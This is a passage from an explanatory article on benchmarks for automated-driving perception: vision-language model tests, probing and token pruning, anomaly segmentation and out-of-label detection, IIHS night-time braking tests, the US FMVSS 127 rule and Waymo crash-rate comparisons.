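The reference answers are also flawed. They come from the direction taken in the original recording, and people agreed with that direction in only 61% of the unedited scenes, presumably because other directions were safe too. When the added objects blocked those alternatives, people's scores rose but the models' average fell. Taniguchi and colleagues did not ask the models whether they had detected the object, so a model that chose wrongly could have missed it, misjudged movement or prioritised the wrong thing.

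The motion scenes are still pictures, which might put models at a disadvantage. In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) instead showed 30 licensed drivers and five models short clips from 100 driving videos and asked whether an accident was about to happen. Half of the videos ended in an accident. They scored the answers with F1, averaged over accident and non-accident clips. F1 combines the share of accidents a viewer predicts with the share of accident predictions that are right.

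In the earliest clips, which ended 4.5 seconds before the event, the drivers scored 0.46, while the two commercial models scored 0.54 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 0.55 (o4-mini). In the last clips, which ended half a second before the event, the drivers scored 0.88 and both models scored 0.62. The models gained little from the later footage that made the outcome clear to the drivers. Prompts that directed attention, such as an instruction to focus especially on the vehicle, raised Gemini's final score to 0.67 and o4-mini's to 0.63, though both gains are within the margin of error. A narrower instruction may help when the danger comes from the thing it names.

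The newest commercial models in these studies, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, were released in 2025, and GPT-4o was released in 2024. General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, so a frontier model released in 2026 could exceed any of these scores.

### Information that a model has but does not use

The performance of small models matters separately because a car's computer may be unable to run a large one. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) therefore chose six models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. They examined whether a model contained the information needed to answer a question even when its answer was wrong.

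Using a driving simulator, they made sets of images that were identical except for one feature, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They put the object at distances from 5 to 50 metres and asked the model about it directly. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the model, to tell the images apart. If the probe succeeds on new images, that layer contains the information in an easily readable form. To compare tasks with different numbers of possible answers, they corrected each accuracy *a* for the accuracy *c* expected from chance:

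a′ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

A probe that is right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question, where chance gives 50%, therefore scores 0.5.

Probes on layers from the middle of the vision encoder onward detected a pedestrian or a traffic barrel almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres. They did worse at 30 metres and beyond, especially for the barrel, which at 30 metres covered only 34 by 43 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image. Such a model should therefore encode a child at a nearby kerb but may not encode a ladder far down the road.

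For distant objects, the information became clearer in the layers that combine the image with the question. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the question helps by indicating what to look for. If so, a distant object that no question mentions would not get this help. They did not test that case, since they always asked about the object in the scene.

Theodoridis and colleagues call an error a *perceptual failure* when the last layer lacks the information, and a *cognitive failure* when the probe can read the information there but the model answers wrongly. InternVL3.5 did little better than chance when asked which blinker was on in a truck 5 metres away, while the probe was almost always right. Such gaps between probe and model were also more common when models had to count barrels or say which way a bicycle was heading. A model fine-tuned for driving showed broadly the same patterns.

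In a cognitive failure, the model answers a direct question wrongly, so the failure is not a reporting omission. A better vision encoder won't fix it, because the language model already receives the visual information it needs.

A probe might detect a detail that the model never uses. To check, the researchers shifted a model's internal numbers along the direction that the probe had learned for "no pedestrian" and asked the model to describe the image briefly. Ovis2.5, which had described a person crossing the road, now described the same road without the person. The presence probes also worked on real photographs of pedestrians about 5 metres away, with 82% to 98% accuracy. The results on blinkers and direction of travel come only from simulated images.

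### Image patches discarded for speed

Making a model run faster can also remove information. A vision-language model cuts each image into patches and turns each patch into a *token*, a list of numbers that the language component processes much as it does a word. With V cameras, T frames from each camera and P patches per frame, the language component receives V × T × P tokens. *ST-Prune* (Sha, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts this total at thousands for each decision. *Token pruning* speeds up the model by discarding most of these tokens.

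According to the survey *Transformer-Based Autonomous Driving Models and Deployment-Oriented Compression*, the 2025 pruning method FastDriveVLA keeps image patches that show foreground, such as vehicles, pedestrians and road signs, and filters out the rest. This can narrow the task much as a label set does, because a patch showing a ladder is kept only if the pruner has learned to treat the ladder as foreground.

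Other pruners keep the patches that receive the most attention in the current task. *SAFE-Pruner* (2026), which studies models that control robots, points out that pruning is irreversible because later steps have only the remaining tokens. If the ladder's patches have been pruned, the system can't use them to answer a follow-up question unless it processes the original image again, and the car will have moved by then.

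Sha and colleagues compared their pruner, ST-Prune, with three general-purpose pruners on the driving model DriveMM. The table shows the results with 25% of the tokens kept. The middle row is mean average precision for locating objects, and the last row is BLEU, which measures how closely a description's wording matches a reference.

| Test | All tokens | VisPruner | DivPrune | PACT | ST-Prune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
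| Answer accuracy (DriveLM) | 81.2 | 75.8 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 81.1 |
| Locating objects (NuInstruct) | 22.3 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.3 |
| Descriptions (NuInstruct) | 24.7 | 30.1 | 33.2 | 22.5 | 25.7 |

With DivPrune, the model could no longer locate any objects to the required standard, but its answer accuracy fell by less than five points and its description score rose. Those two scores therefore barely reflected the loss of localization ability. The model may still have registered some objects, such as cars, without being able to place them accurately.

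ST-Prune avoids most of this damage by giving each patch *p* in frame *t* a score:

S(t, p) = ‖x(t, p) − x̄(p)‖² + exp(αt/T)

Here x(t, p) is the patch's token, x̄(p) is the average token at that position over all T frames, and α, which Sha and colleagues set to 2, controls the preference for recent frames. They rescale both terms to the same range before adding them. The first term gives higher scores to patches that change, and the second gives higher scores to patches in the latest frames, which helps keep stationary objects such as stop signs. The pruner then gives priority to high-scoring patches that differ from those it has already kept, and a second stage removes duplicates between neighbouring cameras.

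A ladder far ahead changes little from frame to frame, so whether its tokens are kept would depend on the second term and on how different it looks from the road. Selecting for variety might favour odd objects, but *Prune2Drive* (2025), which describes another pruner of this kind, reports that an orange bus and three white vehicles kept few tokens because the method treats large areas of uniform colour as alike.

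These are individual examples, and nobody appears to have published a test of how often pruning removes rare hazards such as fallen cargo or temporary signs. Such hazards cover few image patches and seldom appear in the standard question sets, so pruning could remove many of them and barely lower a model's benchmark score.

### Telling inability, guessing and omission apart

A model tracking the lead car may not report a child at the kerb. Shin's open instruction distinguishes between a model that can't identify the child and one that just left the child out, but with road images a correct answer could also be a guess based on language. A tester can check for this by editing the child out of the image and asking again, since a model that still reports a child was not relying on the image.

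None of the benchmarks above gives a model both the open and the narrow instruction for the same road image, so none can measure omission. Repeating Shin's comparison with road images would also require the edited pictures. Without them, a model that warns of pedestrians in any street scene would seem to detect the child under the open instruction. If it then failed to mention the child under the narrow instruction, that would count as an omission, even if it had never detected the child.

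## Benchmarks of detectors on objects outside their label set

Rewording a prompt can get a vision-language model to mention a hazard it left out, but it can't help a detector that has no label for the object. Separate benchmarks test detectors on such objects, including stuffed toys, tree stumps and animals. Most of them check whether a system can at least flag the object as unfamiliar.

### Why a new object gets an old label

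The last layer of a classifier gives each class *k* a raw score *z*, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits of all *K* classes into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The probabilities always add up to 1, so a classifier without a "none of these" class has to divide the whole amount among its existing classes. Suppose a classifier with four classes processes two pictures of a mattress, which lies flat in the lane in one and stands on its edge in the other. The logits below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in a real classifier.

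| Class | Flat: logit | Flat: probability | On edge: logit | On edge: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 4.0 | 81% | 1.0 | 10% |
| Car | 2.0 | 11% | 3.0 | 74% |
| Pavement | 1.5 | 7% | 0.5 | 6% |
| Pedestrian | 0.0 | 1% | 1.0 | 10% |

The model labels the flat mattress as road, so a planner that relies on the label will drive over it. It labels the upright mattress as a car, which is a safer mistake because the vehicle will probably brake, although the prediction module may then forecast that the mattress is about to move.

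Softmax also discards information about how well the object fits any class. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. A patch of worn road with logits of 9, 7, 6.5 and 5 therefore gets the same 81% as the mattress, despite much stronger evidence that it is road. In practice, networks are often more confident than in this example. Chan, Lis and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark *SegmentMeIfYouCan* in 2021, note that networks tend to be overconfident even about objects they have never encountered.

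Detectors that draw boxes can miss a mattress by treating it as background. Li, Chen and colleagues note in *CODA* (2022) that training usually treats unknown objects this way. A classifier that has to label every pixel misclassifies the mattress instead.

### From pixel scores to an object mask

Anomaly segmentation tries to recover the missing "none of these" answer. It starts by giving every pixel a score for how unfamiliar it is. The simplest score is 1 minus the largest softmax probability, which comes to 0.19 for the flat mattress and 0.26 for the upright one. Another is the energy:

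E = −log[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The energy keeps the information that softmax discards. It is −4.2 for the flat mattress and −9.2 for the worn road, and a higher value means a less familiar pixel. A third approach, entropy maximisation, trains the network on pictures of unrelated objects so that it gives every class as close to the same probability as possible, which would be 25% each with four classes. It works only to the extent that training on these objects carries over to the real ones.

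With the softmax score and a threshold of 0.15, the system flags both mattresses, but also every patch of road on which the classifier is less than 85% sure. Raising the threshold to 0.22 stops the system from flagging the worn road, but also makes it miss the flat mattress.

Finally, the system joins neighbouring flagged pixels into regions and discards the smallest. In tests on road obstacles, the default procedure of Chan and colleagues drops regions of fewer than 50 pixels. It also picks the threshold that best balances hits and false alarms, which requires knowing the correct answers. A car on the road doesn't have those answers, so it has to use a threshold fixed in advance.

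### What a 1% false alarm rate means

Two measures dominate this field, and both describe pixels. *Precision* is the share of flagged pixels that really belong to an unknown object, and *recall* is the share of the unknown object's pixels that the system flags. Lowering the threshold step by step produces a series of recalls R and precisions P, and average precision (AP) is the area under the resulting curve:

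AP = Σ (R_n − R_(n−1)) × P_n

The false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of harmless pixels that the system flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the pixels on unknown objects.

A 1920 by 1080 camera image has about 2.07 million pixels. If 1% of them are false alarms, that is about 20,700 pixels. The traffic barrel that Theodoridis and colleagues placed 30 metres away covered about 1,460 pixels in an image of this size, so the false alarms would cover about fourteen times as much of the image as the barrel.

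The rarity of obstacles lowers precision further. In the obstacle images of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, obstacles cover 0.12% of the pixels and clear road covers 39%; the rest aren't scored. A full image with these proportions contains about 2,490 obstacle pixels and 810,000 road pixels. At 95% recall and a false positive rate of 1%, a detector flags about 2,360 obstacle pixels and 8,100 pixels of clear road, so its precision is 23%. If the false positive rate falls to 0.07%, which some recent methods reach, precision rises to 81%.

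These results don't measure how often a car would brake unnecessarily, because the 8,100 pixels might form one large false obstacle in the lane or hundreds of specks that the last step removes.

### Progress on camera images since 2021

Chan and colleagues built two sets of images and kept the correct answers private so that developers could not tune their methods to them. The anomaly track has 100 images from the web, each with at least one object, anywhere in the image, that fits none of the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street scenes. The obstacle track has 327 images, some taken at night or in snow, with objects such as sleighs and tree stumps on the road ahead, and only the road area counts toward the score.

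*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) lists recent scores on both tracks. The table shows some of them alongside two of the original 2021 results, all as percentages.

| Method | Anomaly AP | Anomaly FPR95 | Obstacle AP | Obstacle FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax (2021) | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Maximised entropy (2021) | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 |
| PixOOD | 68.9 | 54.3 | 88.9 | 0.3 |
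| UNO | 96.3 | 2.0 | 93.2 | 0.2 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9 | 4.9 | 95.3 | 0.07 |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.07 |

Measured by pixels, the problem looks nearly solved on the obstacle track, where the false positive rate has fallen to less than a tenth of the best 2021 figure. Results are weaker on the anomaly track, which scores the whole street. Even UNO's 2% false positive rate there would be about 34,000 false pixels in a full camera image.

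Detectors do worse when scored by object than by pixel, since a few large, close objects can dominate a pixel score. Chan and colleagues therefore also scored detectors by obstacle, counting one as found only if the flagged region overlapped it enough. They measured overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area, adjusted for regions that cover two obstacles at once. With a required overlap of 50%, the best method of 2021 missed 177 of the 388 obstacles and flagged 158 false regions, about one for every two images. Maximum softmax missed 326 obstacles and flagged 1,503 false regions.

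They summarised these counts as an F1 score, averaged over required overlaps from 25% to 75%:

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false regions)

The best method of 2021 had an F1 score of 34.5 on the anomaly track and 54.2 on the obstacle track. VL-Anomaly, the method in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), reaches 48.7 and 70.1. Its obstacle score is barely above the 69.8 of Mask2Anomaly, the 2023 model it builds on. If misses and false regions were equally common, an F1 of 70 would mean that the system missed or badly outlined three obstacles in ten. A car may still brake for a badly outlined obstacle, so the score somewhat understates the practical value of these systems.

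Much of the recent work relies on foundation models, large networks trained on very broad collections of images. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) takes the internal features of two such networks and learns how they are distributed for each Cityscapes class. A pixel whose features are improbable under every known class gets a high anomaly score. A third model, SAM3, then divides the image into segments, and the method averages the scores within each segment so that an object gets one score instead of scattered pixel scores. SAFe set a record on the obstacle track.

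In its last step, SAFe gives SAM3 the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and resets the anomaly score to the image's minimum wherever SAM3 finds one of them. This removes false alarms such as a drawing on the asphalt, but it would also erase a flat ladder if SAM3 included the ladder in its road segment. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) looks for low confidence within the road area. Because this produces false alarms on textured surfaces, it then suppresses areas that are smooth in estimated depth. That step could also suppress a thin object lying flat.

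Mu and colleagues raise a different objection, that most methods detect strange textures and ignore whether an object is in a strange place. A traffic cone is harmless on the verge and a hazard in the lane, but it looks equally familiar in both. They created more than 6,000 training images by moving ordinary roadside objects onto the road. Their method has an AP of 96.6 on the anomaly track, against 68.9 for PixOOD. On Lost & Found, an older dataset of small objects on German streets, it scores 77.8 against PixOOD's 93.6. Mu and colleagues attribute their lower score there to the method's reliance on layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects. Because the ranking reverses between the two datasets, a high score on one is weak evidence of how well a method would work on other roads.

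The benchmarks also barely test how systems handle pedestrians and signs. When Chan and colleagues tested on Lost & Found, they removed the images with people and bicycles, because networks trained on Cityscapes already know those classes. A child at the kerb would be outside the scored area of the obstacle track. The "ramp closed" sign would count as a familiar object on the anomaly track, since Cityscapes has a class for traffic signs. A system would lose no points for failing to understand the sign.

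### Objects that get no box

CODA tests box detectors on 1,500 scenes that Li and colleagues selected from three existing driving datasets. The scenes contain 5,937 objects in 34 classes. Over 90% of the objects belong to classes that common driving datasets leave out, such as dogs, pushchairs and debris, though traffic cones and barriers make up a large part.

The main measure on CODA was average recall, the share of objects that a detector boxes, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well the box fits. Labels did not count in the main comparison, so a box marked "pedestrian" around a traffic cone was a success. The best result came from RetinaNet, a standard detector trained on the BDD100K driving dataset, which had an average recall of 40.4% on BDD100K's own test images and 12.8% on CODA. Even when a box only had to overlap the object by 50%, no detector found more than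 about a quarter of the objects. Because wrong labels carried no penalty, most of these failures are missed detections or badly placed boxes.

ORE, a detector designed for unknown objects, scored 8.3%, only slightly better than the 6.8% of an ordinary detector trained on the same data. Training on more classes seems to have helped more, since detectors trained on BDD100K, which has the largest label set of the three training datasets, did best on the new classes.

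CODA exaggerates detectors' weakness, partly by design. Most of its scenes come from ONCE, a collection of one million scenes. To find candidates there, Li and colleagues clustered lidar points into objects and removed every object that a good detector had recognised. People checked the rest and kept 1,057 scenes, about 0.1% of the collection. Objects that detectors easily recognise therefore had little chance of being included, and detectors do score lower on the ONCE scenes than on CODA as a whole.

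The lidar clustering method used to select objects for CODA outperformed the detectors tested on them. On a hand-picked part of CODA, it boxed 45% of the large objects and 24% of the medium-sized ones, with a required overlap of 50%, compared with 8% and 7% for Faster R-CNN, a standard camera detector. Like Autoware's clustering step, the method needs no label for an object, but both might remove a ladder lying flat along with the ground points.

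### Unknown objects in lidar data

Clustering uses only shape, but Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* that a trained network that assigns classes to lidar points is again limited by its label set. They drove a car with eight cameras and a high-resolution lidar past objects such as a chair, a computer monitor and a surfboard. They staged 68 of their 70 recordings on quiet roads, with two people watching for traffic while a third put the objects down. The other two recordings show objects that were already lying on public roads.

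Five methods adapted from camera images all did badly. The best, which compares the outputs of three separately trained networks, had an AP of 5.2% and an FPR95 of 58%. RbA had an AP of 0.8%, compared with 90.9% on the camera anomaly track.

Flagging points at random would give an AP of about 0.05%, because only a few dozen of the around 100,000 points in a scan belong to the unknown object. The best method's AP is roughly a hundred times higher, but the method is still far from usable. Measured per object, it found 17% of the unknown objects within 50 metres that had at least five lidar points.

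In one scan, the network labelled a chair on the road "other-vehicle" with high certainty. Nekrasov and colleagues report that large unknown objects are often classified as vehicles or pedestrians. The anomaly score fails in these cases, but the object stays in the scene description and the car can still avoid it. A low AP therefore measures failure to flag objects as unfamiliar, and a car would still have braked for some of the objects missed.

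### Longer lists of words

Flagging an object as unknown may not be enough for the planner, which might reasonably drive over a plastic bag but not over a toolbox. *Open-vocabulary* models address this by matching parts of an image to written words, so engineers can add classes without new training labels. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) argues that animals, debris, construction tools and unusual vehicles call for different responses, and tests a model with the 19 Cityscapes classes plus 150 other concepts. In cluttered scenes, the model's predictions were more stable than those of S2M, an anomaly method that often marked familiar objects as unknown.

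The list is much longer but still limited. If it doesn't include "ladder" or something close to it, the model has to choose the nearest of its 169 entries, and the same arithmetic applies as in the mattress example. Delić and colleagues make a similar complaint about VL4AD, an earlier method that depends on a handwritten dictionary of concepts.

### Choosing and naming the hazard in dashcam video

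*COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) is a competition benchmark of over 200 dashcam videos with hazards such as kangaroos, wild boar, smoke and blowing plastic bags. Entrants had to determine when the driver began to react, which objects were hazardous and what those objects were. Because the organisers supplied boxes around the objects in every frame, the competition tested whether a system could select and name hazards that had already been located, but not whether it could detect them itself.

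*Addressing Out-of-Label Hazard Detection in Dashcam Videos* (Duong and Gomez-Krämer, 2025) describes the entry that won the competition against 31 other teams. The entry scored an average of 0.573 out of 1 across the tasks. It inferred the driver's reaction from unusual changes in speed and sound, combined a set of simple rules to choose the hazard, and used vision-language models to name it.

The runners-up, Picek, Čermák and Hanzl (2024), in *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving*, scored 0.518 and published a breakdown:

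| Task | Score | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|
| When the driver reacted | 0.821 | 0.688 for assuming a reaction from the first frame |
| Which objects were hazardous | 0.570 | 0.355 for flagging every object |
| What the hazard was | 0.162 | 0.009 for the organisers' baseline |

The first task therefore contributes most to the overall score. It concerns a human driver's behaviour, and even weak methods score high on it. A car that has to brake for itself can't use a driver's braking to find hazards.

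Naming was by far the weakest result, and the score of 0.162 is generous because an answer counted if the right word appeared anywhere in it. Picek and colleagues therefore had their vision-language model propose several labels and submitted the five most frequent words. For a picture of a bush blocking the road, one set of proposals was "Vehicle bush animal obstacle hazard". Short sentences, which are closer to what a driver or an engineer could use, scored 0.069. Many of the objects were small and blurred, which hurt naming in particular.

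Picek and colleagues chose the hazards by running an ordinary image classifier and ruling out anything it labelled as normal traffic. The first classifier they tried labelled pedestrians "bulletproof vests". The second was better with people but often labelled small or dimly lit vehicles "tank" or "cloud", so the team added both words to the list of harmless objects. This change worked for the competition, but it would also have ruled out a real tank as a hazard.

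*2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025), the successor to COOOL, required a written report of each incident. It combined COOOL with two other collections, for a total of about 700 videos, and divided the task into smaller questions, such as when the incident began, what type it was and who was involved. The team NotSoDeep led the open leaderboard of 29 teams with a score of 0.1518, ahead of the Japanese company Turing with 0.1498.

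The score averages three measures of how closely a report matches reference descriptions, so those numbers don't mean that the systems understood 15% of the incidents. One of the three measures was below 0.01 for all the leading teams. The score also can't separate the top entries. Yokoi, Sasaki and Yamaguchi, who built Turing's entry, report in *Hierarchical Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Incident Reports from Dashcam Videos* (2025) that three people compared the team's draft reports blind and had no clear preference between two versions whose scores differed by 0.0049. That difference is more than twice the gap between first and second place.

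The Turing team first gave whole videos to a vision-language model, but this took a lot of computation, and the model often missed the critical event. They then had one model describe every tenth frame, a second use the descriptions to find the moment of the incident, and a third write the report from the frames around that moment. The first model also received a map of where a driver had looked, which a driverless car would not have. Each clip took a few minutes to process on eight data-centre chips. A system like this could sort recordings for engineers after a drive, but it is far too slow to control a car.

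### From a score to a rate per mile

Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014, according to figures from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety that Nekrasov and colleagues cite. Those were overwhelmingly crashes of human drivers. A comparable estimate for an automated vehicle would need at least two quantities:

dangerous misses per mile = hazards met per mile × share of those hazards missed

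The benchmarks measure how often a detector misses an object, not how often a car meets one, and they use only objects chosen because they were strange or hard to detect. If a car met debris in its lane once in 10,000 miles and its detector missed a tenth of it, there would be one dangerous miss in 100,000 miles. If the car met debris once in 1,000 miles, the same detector would have ten over the same distance. CODA's figure of 0.1% of scenes can't supply the encounter rate, because it excludes every object that the filter or the checkers rejected and counts scenes rather than miles.

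Most of these tests score single images or scans, so the share of objects a detector would miss while driving is uncertain. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour takes 3.6 seconds to cover 50 metres, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second takes 108 images. A detector that misses a mattress in the first image has another 107 chances to find it, and the mattress appears larger each time. If the misses were independent, the detector would almost certainly find it. But a mattress that resembles road in one frame will usually resemble road in the next, and single-image scores don't measure how strongly the misses are correlated.

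Every picture in the anomaly track of *SegmentMeIfYouCan* contains an unknown object, whereas a car may drive for hours without meeting one. A developer who wants to know how often a detector's false alarms would make a car brake for a shadow therefore has to run the detector on long stretches of ordinary, empty road.

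## Track tests and crash rates of whole vehicles

Track tests and crash rates measure the whole vehicle, including the planner and brakes, which detector benchmarks leave out. On a track, engineers stage one hazard repeatedly and record whether the car stops. A crash rate is a fleet's collisions divided by the miles it has driven, so it includes collisions caused by hazards that no engineer thought to stage. But it doesn't show what the cars detected.

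### Reflective clothing at a dark crosswalk

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested pedestrian AEB in three 2023 SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. All three systems used cameras, and two also had radar.

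Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult dummy crossed from the near or far side. The dummy wore white clothing, black clothing, or black clothing with either a reflective jacket or reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Lighting at the crosswalk was 0, 10 or 20 lux. Federal guidance recommends 20 lux. The cars used low beams, except in some runs with the dummy in black on an unlit road.

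The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of 55 runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59, and the Subaru Forester in one of 53 (2%). The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), gives the average speed reduction with low beams. Each cell lists the results at 0, 10 and 20 lux, in that order.

| Car | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
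|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 0%, 9%, 39% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 95%, 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 30%, 31%, 84% | 53%, 58%, 62% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 38%, 33%, 32% |
| Subaru Forester | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 82%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

The clearest result came from the Mazda at 20 lux, which slowed by 84% for the dummy in black but did not slow at all when the researchers added reflective strips to the same clothes. Road workers wear a similar pattern because human drivers recognise a walking person more easily when they see strips moving with the joints.

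Kidd and Spivey suggest that the two systems may have registered the strips as separate pieces rather than as one human form. They also warn that standard dummies may lead carmakers to design their algorithms too narrowly. In the IIHS's rating tests, the dummies always wear black shirts and blue trousers. The CR-V had earned the second-best rating, "advanced", in the night version of those tests.

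The results fit only part of that warning. If Honda had tuned its system to dark clothing, the CR-V should have done best with the dummy in black, but it did best with white. The results would fit better with a system tuned to an unbroken human outline, since white clothes keep the outline and strips break it up. But that doesn't explain why the CR-V didn't respond to the reflective jacket. The Forester, which had the top night rating, did well in nearly every test condition, so a good score on the standard dummy doesn't imply a narrow design. Testing the idea properly would require knowing what data each carmaker used in development.

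The test can't show why a car didn't brake for the dummy, because the researchers recorded the car's speed, position and video, but not the system's list of detected objects. The system may have missed the dummy, misclassified it, or detected a person with too little confidence to trigger braking.

The strips in this test were on black fabric, whereas real safety clothing is usually bright orange or yellow. AAA, the American motoring association, tested the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that the clothing's effects at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Across AAA's tests, cars avoided the dummy at night 60% of the time in 2025, up from 0% in 2019.

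Crash records show a similar weakness in the dark. The IIHS found that pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness.

### What the US braking rule requires

Carmakers have a strong reason to design for whatever hazards a regulator tests. In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) sets performance tests for AEB on new cars and light trucks. The country's road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopted it in May 2024. The text is in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the government's online code of regulations. The car must warn the driver and then stop or slow by itself without touching the dummy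 in each of these situations:

| Dummy | Movement | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Crosses from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Daylight or dark |
| Adult | Crosses from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Child | Steps out from behind parked cars on the right at 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult | Stands still, facing away | 10–55 km/h | Daylight or dark |
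| Adult | Walks ahead of the car at 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Daylight or dark |

In the dark, the car must pass with low beams and again with high beams. The tester can pick any speed in the range, which makes it harder to tune a system to one exact run. Each run begins four seconds before the car would reach the dummy. For a car at 60 km/h and a dummy crossing the road, that is about 67 metres away.

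The procedure varies speed, direction and light, but not the mannequin's clothing. "Dark" means at most 0.2 lux and "daylight" at least 2,000, so a street lit to 10 or 20 lux, as in the IIHS test, falls between the two. The child mannequin appears only in daylight. Testers don't run the car in rain or fog, and they keep other vehicles and objects at least 7.4 metres from its path unless the scenario calls for them.

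The rule defines AEB as a system that detects imminent collisions with "vehicles, objects, and road users", but its avoidance tests use only a lead vehicle and pedestrians, so no test requires a car to brake for debris. The only flat object in the procedure is a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick, and a car fails if it brakes hard for it. This test guards against sudden braking, which can cause a crash on an open road. But the tests give carmakers a reason to make their systems ignore flat objects in the lane, without giving them a similar reason to detect debris such as a ladder.

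As of early December 2026, most manufacturers still have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate. On 24 November, NHTSA proposed moving the date to 1 September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. The proposal is not yet law and is open for comment for 60 days after publication, although NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (2026), describes the extension as settled. NHTSA argues that the technology has progressed less than expected. In its preliminary tests, model-year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

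*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) recounts that the carmakers' trade association petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule and went to court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month. NHTSA estimates that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, which called delaying the rule unnecessary. The group finds it "particularly confounding" that the government is meanwhile speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

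### Waymo's crash rates

AEB is a backup for a human driver. For cars with no driver, the main evidence comes from Waymo, the only large robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage. The usual calculation multiplies a human crash rate by the miles Waymo drove, which gives the number of crashes that human drivers would be expected to have, and compares it with Waymo's count:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes / expected crashes)

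*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison, and is by Waymo's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles without a driver and divides the crashes into eleven types. The human rates come from police-reported crashes and state mileage data, matched to the vehicle types, road types and places in which Waymo operated. According to Waymo's summary of the paper, crashes that injured a pedestrian were 92% less frequent than the human benchmark. The reduction was 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96% for injury crashes at intersections.

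Waymo (2026) reports over 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer causing any reported injury. Quartz (2026) reports 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes over the same miles.

Percentages like these can rest on very few crashes. Waymo's online dashboard lists 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes, or 87 fewer, which implies about 7 crashes against about 94 expected from the human benchmark. If crashes occur independently (a Poisson process), a count of 7 has a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 14.4, which puts the reduction between 85% and 97%. The same calculation for serious injuries, where Waymo reports 47 fewer crashes through March 2026, gives 3 crashes against 50 expected and a reduction between 82% and 99%. These intervals allow for chance in Waymo's count but not in the benchmark, though chance still can't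 plausibly account for differences this large.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the IIHS, found a smaller but still large advantage for Waymo over human drivers across about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers had to use reports that companies file under a federal order, which include scrapes that no ordinary driver would report to the police. They discarded about a quarter of the reports, such as those of incidents off public roads, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported.

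That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, 68% fewer than expected at the human crash rate. The injury crash rate was 81% lower than for human drivers. The human figures include only crashes that drivers reported, and about half of all crashes go unreported, so this comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage.

### Objections to the comparison

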